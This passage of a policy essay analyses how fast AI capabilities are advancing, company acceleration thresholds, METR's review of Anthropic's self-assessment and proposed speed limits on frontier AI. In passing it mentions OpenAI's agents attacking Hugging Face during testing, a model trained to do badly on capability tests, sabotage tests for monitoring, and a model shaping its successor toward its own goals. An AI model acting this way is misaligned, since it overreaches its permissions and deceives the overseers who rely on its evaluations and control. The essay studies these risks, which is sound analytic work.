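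| Test a model for as long as GPT-4 | 6 months | 92 hours | 59 hours | 40 hours |
| Pass a law as quickly as California did | 12 months | 51 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| Retrain workers in a two-year course | 24 months | 16 hours | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| Bring in duties like the EU's for general-purpose models | 51 months | 1.1 hours | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

At a four-month doubling time, legislators as slow as the EU's would have to propose their law when the best AI could manage only tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and they could hardly know then what to regulate.

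By November 2026 the longest reported horizon was about 40 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 2.1 doublings, or between 6 and 14 months at these rates. A new law that took as long as California's would be late unless each doubling took as long as seven months.

These results assume that danger begins at 167 hours, which nobody has shown. If the dangerous level is twice as high, people have one more doubling time to prepare. If the danger depends on AI doing messy work reliably, they may have about 20 months more, because Ramez Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that AI's performance on real work lags its benchmark performance by that much at a four-month doubling time. Defenders would get much less of that extra time against a hacker who can keep trying until something works.

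### Why change could outrun institutions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, the paper imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the US government to choose a much riskier course.

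If progress became ten times as fast and people also thought ten times as fast, history would turn out the same, only sooner. But people and many institutions wouldn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that for them, it would be like living through the same century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their forecast rests on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort should grow far faster. They accept that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. That would delay some dangers as well as some cures, because a new weapon has to work in the physical world.

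MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare now for such rapid progress, partly because some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help solve them. They don't claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

The worry that technology changes faster than the laws and ethical rules that apply to it is older than modern AI. The law professor Gary Marchant and others call this the pacing problem, a name unrelated to the recent calls to pace the frontier. In 2009, the writer Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. If he was right, technology will eventually outpace institutions even if its growth rate stays constant.

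David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster development shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still change the technology easily. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar problem in AI policy, where uncertainty makes people want to put off action even though delay has risks too. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can later correct.

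Late responses sometimes work. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930. By 1974, when chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Governments agreed on limits in 1987, and rich countries had nearly stopped production by 1996. A response that took 22 years was good enough because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can recover. A misjudged AI system might leave much less time to respond, or do permanent damage.

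AI Impacts raises the more basic objection that deliberate steering may not have played much part in civilisation's survival. If people have mostly got by without it, having less time to deliberate matters less than it seems. But deliberation does seem to have mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, and a single failure of that kind could have ended civilisation.

### The reply that adoption sets the speed

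The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society does not have to keep up with AI's capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which happens at its own speed. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods keep improving quickly. Narayanan repeated this forecast in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

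In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think we needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities grow, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. They point to air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century although everyone can see the drawbacks.

They also argue that widely quoted adoption figures are misleading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

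Surveys since then show that many firms use AI but few depend on it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts official American figures up to October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49 employees. The figure for the largest firms was about 13 percent in September 2025, but most of the increase may not be real, because the Census Bureau later broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function.

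*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

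Small businesses show the same pattern. In an August 2026 survey of owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs business programme, 86 percent used AI, up from 56 percent two years earlier, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) also reports that 74 percent of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. Owners who join such a programme are probably more interested in new methods than most owners.

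The strongest evidence for rapid adoption is the number of people who use AI at all. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40 percent of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. Even so, the later surveys largely support Narayanan and Kapoor on work and productivity, because firms have started using AI much faster than they have reorganised themselves around it.

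That could change if more capable AI removes the obstacles itself, by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that it will. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so slow early effects don't show that the eventual change will be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adoption varies a lot: coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, while experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030.

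*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models adoption with an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. A number called *κ* (kappa) sets how quickly firms move along it. As an invented example, suppose AI can do 40 percent of all work tasks and firms eventually hand half of those over to it, or 20 percent of the total.

| *κ* | Time to go from 10% to 90% of final adoption | Tasks handed to AI in the busiest two years |
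|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 15 years | 3% of all tasks |
| 2 | about 2 years | 15% of all tasks |

AI is equally capable in both rows, but only the firms in the second row hand over most of the tasks within the two years a worker needs to retrain. So the response-time test for jobs should compare retraining time with the speed of adoption. Capability still matters because it determines how many tasks firms could hand over if adoption suddenly became easier.

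### Harms that need no wide adoption

A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that their argument about slow adoption applies to the labour market. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders' ability to keep up with attackers.

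They oppose strict limits on who can use advanced AI, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Limits would therefore keep a dangerous capability from the public only briefly. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For computers, that means using AI to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as those of technology companies. For biological weapons, it includes better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

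This plan gives a software company time to fix a flaw within 90 days and users 30 more days to install the fix, if four months pass before anyone can download a model as good as the frontier models. But WannaCry showed that many hospitals can't install even one urgent fix within two months, and a capable AI might find hundreds of flaws at once. A few months' delay could therefore matter a great deal to the organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor most want to protect.

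Resilience also takes time to build. They acknowledge that it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at providing these. A government that takes years to provide them won't be ready for a capability that arrives in ten months. So their argument against worrying about the speed of AI development depends on governments preparing before they see the danger.

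The Hugging Face attack also doesn't fit the claim that risks arise only when companies deploy AI. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so the attack didn't depend on customers adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a poorly isolated computer is already a kind of deployment. That would be a reasonable use of the word, but then deployment can begin before a product exists, and slow adoption by customers doesn't protect against such accidents.

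### Whether AI also shortens response times

AI can help defenders as well as attackers. For years, anyone has been able to use automatic tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools made software safer overall, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful and that for a while teenagers could take major websites offline.

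AI speeds up some stages of a response more than others. It can watch millions of events for signs of trouble, summarise what happened and write a fix. It can't easily hurry a parliament, a court or a hospital that has to keep its machines running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on it almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

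Suppose a response takes a year, and AI makes every stage except deciding ten times as fast. (The durations are invented.)

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Understanding | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Deciding | 5 months | 5 months |
| Carrying out | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Total | 12 months | 5.7 months |

The response is only about twice as fast, because nearly all of the time is now spent deciding. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 1.4 times during the response instead of 3. But if AI also speeds up AI research and cuts the doubling time to two months, the horizon doubles 2.9 times, so defenders are hardly better off.

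People could also let AI make the decisions, but they might then lose the control that the response was meant to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to assess it, and the power to change the outcome. Someone who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour has little control, even if she is formally responsible for every decision.

Making some decisions in advance is a safer way to save time. A regulator can reserve a provisional meeting date before the trial results arrive, and a company can decide before running a test which result would stop a launch. But Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because people who decide earlier know less about what they are deciding.

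## Setting a threshold for acceleration

AI companies can decide in advance how much acceleration would require extra safeguards or a pause. Several have written such a threshold into their safety policies. Most of these thresholds concern AI that does AI research, because such AI could shorten the doubling time and leave everyone else less time to respond.

### How AI research could speed itself up

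Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn improve AI. Researchers track this progress as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but with twice the effort available, so its duration changes by a factor of

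2^(1/*r*) / 2

The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. When *r* is 1, growth is steadily exponential, and above 1 it accelerates. When *r* is 2, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible in practice, so something such as a shortage of chips would have to limit growth.

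Real research still needs people, experiments and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, therefore uses a more general condition. It asks when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that it would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power:

*r* × *s* × 6.5 > 1

Here *s* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if each index point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

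Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies did not yet clearly show that AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. The left side of the condition is then about 0.56. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, until the effect died out.

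This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency multiplies by 3, 3.5 or even 10 each year. If it grows tenfold, *r* is about 2.1, and each index point has to add only 7 percent to research effort, less than the 9 percent they estimate. But they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would add about 4 percent per point, which is too little even if efficiency grows tenfold.

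They expect the gain per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the gain could fall again as the loop runs into bottlenecks. If code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. New ideas also need testing, and about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

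Acceleration may also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check and slowly at everything else. The economy might then change little, but narrow acceleration would not necessarily be safe. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into another computer has worked, so AI could improve quickly at hacking too.

A company can speed up a lot without meeting this condition, because in practice it keeps buying chips and hiring people. So even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop could not yet sustain itself, AI could already have doubled the pace of progress at one company.

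### The thresholds compared

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards it needs as its models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic has to observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

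The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if progress stays fast enough for several months that a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

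The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that has sped up AI progress "substantially" compared with historical rates. A higher level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought proposed a threshold for all AI companies. He considers an AI system very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. For example, the computing power needed to train a model of given ability would halve every 4 months instead of every 12. He wants companies to prepare before that point, so he proposes that they pause at a twofold acceleration unless they already have strong protections.

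| Threshold | Required speed | Baseline | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times, for all capability progress | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Two years' progress in one | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
| OpenAI, High | No multiple | Researchers' work in 2024 | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 times, for a generation of models | Progress in 2024 | Several months | No further development until adequate safeguards exist |
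| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | None | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Davidson, warning sign | 2 times, for software only | 2020 to 2023 | 18 months | Pause unless protections are in place |
| Davidson, danger threshold | 3 times, for software only | 2020 to 2023 | None | The protections should already exist |

In every case, the company judges its own progress. Davidson would add surveys and randomised trials among the company's staff, partly so that outsiders can follow its reasoning.

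We can't compare the multiples directly, because some cover all progress and others only software. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power have contributed equally to progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. If software progress becomes three times as fast, total progress rises from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1, so it doubles. Davidson's threefold threshold for software is therefore about equivalent to Anthropic's twofold threshold for total progress, and his warning sign would appear when total progress was only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's fivefold threshold for total progress would require software progress to be nine times as fast.

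The baselines differ too. Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, so a company that now gained 30 points a year would be moving twice as fast as the later baseline and almost four times as fast as the earlier one. Progress had also nearly doubled from the earlier baseline in 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. A threshold with a 2020 to 2023 baseline therefore needs to test what caused the speedup, or it might already have been crossed.

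### How Anthropic graded itself

Anthropic has had to decide several times in 2026 whether its AI was speeding up research too much. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

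Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. A month later, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and supervision, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months mainly shows how quickly people are handing control of the work to Claude.

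METR disagreed with the August judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR, which had also seen a private version of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

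Anthropic then changed its position within days. In early November, it said in a draft prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. On 10 November, it filed another version of the prospectus, this time saying that it had met the threshold, citing expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

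In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Counting expected progress is a strength of the policy, since a company that waited for proof would add its safeguards late. But the July policy already had this rule when Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in August. Either Anthropic's expectations changed in those three months, or it applied the rule less strictly the first time.

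A company that assesses its own acceleration may understate it to avoid expensive safeguards or overstate it to impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from its reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

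That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from everyone. A second group of auditors, or a government agency, could examine the same evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. The finding would then no longer depend on one organisation's reading of data that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Its best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Other causes, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, may have started it, but Rodriguez reports that METR does not think they explain why it has lasted.

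Anthropic's threshold doesn't make clear whether that 80 percent is enough. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed in METR's estimate of 1.9 times, AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This would fall short if the threshold requires AI itself to account for a full doubling, but it might be enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain.

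Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She also calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.
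2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work faster by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, researchers may therefore need to work about 10 times as fast.

If she is right, AI will have already transformed the work inside the company by the time a twofold threshold is crossed. But the second step depends on how much researchers' work matters compared with experiments. The range of 4 to 9 assumes that researchers' work accounts for half of the progress in algorithms. The range becomes about 3 to 5 if that share is two thirds, and 8 to 27 if it is one third.

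Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, of about 12 times. According to The Indian Express, that is double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. However, the figure comes largely from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

OpenAI asked its researchers a more demanding question and got a much lower figure. The median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. If output rises in proportion to staff, a team of six with agents produces as much as a team of ten without them, so agents multiply output by about 1.7. The figure may be lower because the two companies differ, or because researchers are reluctant to give up their colleagues. Still, people tend to answer more carefully when they have to say what they would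 give up.

There is also direct evidence that AI can't yet do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In the published method, which the agents had not seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains.

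Epoch's test was early and covered a single method, but its result fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant can make a team much faster without being able to replace it. The Epoch result is therefore stronger evidence against full automation than against a doubled pace.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this. Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't tell whether AI's acceleration of AI research has become strong enough to sustain itself without knowing how much each new model adds to research effort and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the figures needed to judge this: the growth of algorithmic efficiency,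 the split of research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

Whether the cause of an acceleration should matter is debatable. A hospital that needs to fix its computers has the same amount of time whether new chips or AI caused the acceleration. But the cause affects what comes next, because AI that speeds up research may soon produce AI that speeds it up further. Davidson sensibly asks companies to pause at least temporarily when software progress doubles, and to investigate the cause during the pause.

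### How a threshold can fail

A threshold can miss gradual acceleration. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles three times in the first year, and the number of doublings rises by 25 percent each year after that.

| Year | Doublings in the year | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 0 | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | | 8 times |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 13 times |
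| 2 | 4.7 | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 26 times |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 58 times |
| 4 | 7.3 | 1.25 times | 2.44 times | 160 times |

By year 4 progress is more than twice as fast as at the start, but it has never been twice as fast as in the previous year. A test for doubling relative to the previous year would never trip, even if this continued for decades. A fixed baseline solves this, and Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Davidson's thresholds all have one in some form. But if a company moves the baseline when it revises its policy, the same problem returns more slowly.

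Even with a fixed baseline, a threshold can trip too late. If a test requires six months of doubled speed, a normal year's progress happens before it trips. At a normal doubling time of four months, that is three doublings, enough to raise a 40-hour time horizon to 320 hours. Davidson's warning sign requires three years' worth of software progress within 18 months. He chose the long period so that a few lucky months would not trigger a pause, but he would accept one year's progress in six months as a warning sign if AI is very likely the cause.

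Shorter tests can detect acceleration sooner but are less reliable. In six months, the time horizon would normally double 1.5 times, and at twice the speed it would double 3 times. METR's likely range for a single model can be wider than that difference, so a six-month test using these measurements could easily give a false alarm or miss a real change. A company could use a short test to trigger an investigation and a longer one to trigger a pause. A false alarm from the short test would then waste some staff time but wouldn't stop the company's work.

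Acceleration may also happen too suddenly for tests of past progress to catch, so Davidson proposes testing what a new model can do. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that if it can't do five of them without help, it couldn't greatly speed up progress. If the model can do five, the company pauses, lets a few employees use it, and measures how much faster they work. The test must be easy enough that any model that could triple the pace of progress would pass.

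The word "sustained" creates a loophole. Suppose a rule applies only after six consecutive months of doubled speed, and a company makes progress at triple speed for five months and then rests for one. It gains 15 months' worth of normal progress every half year, or 2.5 times the usual pace, without triggering the rule. This could also happen by accident, since companies release models at irregular intervals. Measuring the total progress over any six months would close the loophole.

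Steady exponential growth never crosses a rate threshold, however capable AI becomes. In three years, a constant doubling time of four months would take the time horizon from 40 hours to about 20,000 hours, which is about ten years of full-time work for one person. Such a system could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated, so a company also needs thresholds for the level of capability.

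### Whether people can still check the work

A rate threshold also can't show whether people are keeping up with the research they are supposed to supervise. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that would help and argue that no single one is enough. They are particularly concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets.

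Some of the measures track how much research AI does. Companies could report how their researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of their research budget goes to computing power instead of staff. A rising share for computing power could mean that AI is replacing researchers, though it could also mean that chips have become more expensive. The measure closest to the software progress in Davidson's threshold is how much less computing power a company needs each year for the same performance.

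A company can also measure its supervision of AI directly. It can tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a test environment and count how often its monitoring catches the attempt. It can also check a sample of AI-written code for defects that reviewers missed, and list the actions that AI may take without human approval. The sabotage test measures only whether the company would catch an AI that tries to cause harm, not whether any AI would try.

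Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps the teams that make models more capable. This would address a gap in all the thresholds above, which apply to a doubled pace in the same way whether or not safety research has doubled too. OpenAI has reported that the working time its researchers documented for safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026. This large increase in effort doesn't show how much more the researchers learned.

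The measures are most useful together. If AI makes more of a company's important research decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the company has reason to slow down, even if its progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. Companies could then report these figures without showing competitors how they got faster, the concern that led McCandlish to redact METR's evidence.

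## Choosing what a speed limit should cap

An acceleration threshold defines when a company should act, but a company or government that then wants to slow down still has to decide what to limit. To turn "AI is moving too fast" into a usable rule, it must choose a quantity to cap, set a number for the cap and specify what an inspector should examine.

### Four quantities

| What the rule limits | Example | What an inspector has to know | What the rule leaves open |
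|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per period | One doubling of the time horizon a year | How capable the best unreleased model is | How dangerous each gain is |
| Computing power for research | 5 percent of a company's chips | What the chips are doing | How much progress the remaining research makes |
| Models used for research | No model less than nine months old | Which models help the researchers | The same |
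| Risk | A 1 percent chance of catastrophe a month | How likely a catastrophe is | How long progress will take |

A limit on capability can cap the amount added each year or the yearly growth rate. If the longest time horizon is 40 hours and a rule allows 40 more hours a year, the horizon reaches 160 hours after three years, and its yearly growth falls from 100 percent to 33 percent. If the rule instead allows one doubling a year, the horizon reaches 320 hours after three years, with 160 of those hours added in the third year. The doubling limit is looser and makes sense only if defenders' tools improve as fast as AI does.

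Most people mean capability when they talk about pace, but capability is awkward to limit directly. A company finds out how capable a model is only after training it, and might train it to do badly on the test. Inspectors can check the chips and the research models before training, although these determine the pace only indirectly. A cap on risk would limit what people ultimately care about, but nobody can measure risk.

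### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should limit a technology that may turn out to be harmful. People can learn about the technology by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting while evidence accumulates. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, and waiting postpones the benefits.

Suppose each unit of a technology gives society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is safe and does harm of 3 a year if it is dangerous. There is an 80 percent chance that it is safe. The company building it gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm. People can find out whether the technology is safe only by using it, and using one unit for a year is enough.

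| Plan over two years | Value to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up to 10 units at once | 4 | 12 |
| Use 1 unit, then scale up to 10 if it is safe | 7.6 | 8.4 |

The company would rush, although the small first step is better for society. A regulator could allow one unit in the first year and raise the limit to ten only if the evidence is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call such a rule an adaptive speed limit. For each date, the regulator sets the highest level of the technology the company may reach, so the largest increment allowed is the gap between that level and the present one. She sets the limit at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information, and she changes it as new evidence arrives.

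Their first theorem shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator can't tell how the company learns or how much risk it will accept. If the company knows nothing more than she does, she can't do better than the plan she would have chosen herself. If it knows more, it may stay below the limit. This doesn't harm society, because a company more willing to take risks than society is will hold back only when that is good for society too. In the example, a company that already knew the technology was dangerous wouldn't build even the first unit, and the value to society would rise to 8.8.

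Other policies, such as some that add taxes below the limit, can offer the same worst-case guarantee as the speed limit. But in their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that never gives the regulator a reason to change course. Companies can therefore expect her to stick to it.

The proofs assume that the regulator can see how advanced the technology is and enforce the limit perfectly. They also cover only one company, with no rivals that could overtake it. Harm is assumed to depend on the level the technology has reached and not on how quickly it got there, so a company that has stayed below its limit for years is allowed to catch up in a single jump. If fast gains carry extra risk, a real rule would have to limit the jump as well.

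The theorems specify the form a limit should take but not its value. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo doubted that AI needed any limit yet, because the systems built after the 2023 call for a pause had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month, though the damage was also small.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put numbers to four limits that the US government could impose:

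1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their best models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Compute floors. Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
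3. A lag on research models. Companies may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which has to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The project would generally start with the pause, which is the simplest, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it considers best if the government can run it well. It would choose either the floors or the lag, not both. Its members agree that strict limits should apply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would do good today.

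The publication requirement is meant to keep companies from counting capability research toward the safety floor. Much research makes AI both safer and more capable, so a company could otherwise label almost anything as safety work. If it has to publish the code and results, its competitors also get any improvement in capability, so it has little reason to cheat. But it may then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent and raising it if the research turns out well.

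The lag automatically restricts companies more when progress is faster, so nobody has to measure an acceleration. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the newest model's horizon. If it doubles every two months, the older model has about a twenty-third. People who doubt that progress will accelerate would lose little by accepting this rule, because it would have little effect if they are right. The lag also delays the day when a new model can sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

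The 1 percent ceiling comes from the same judgements as Gan's scenario, in which an 18-month transition at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI. In the project's example, risk ceilings could cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts this at roughly 1 percent a month each. It doesn't show the division, but spreading the hazard over 18 months and three companies gives about that figure:

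−ln(1 − 0.40) / (18 × 3) ≈ 0.0095

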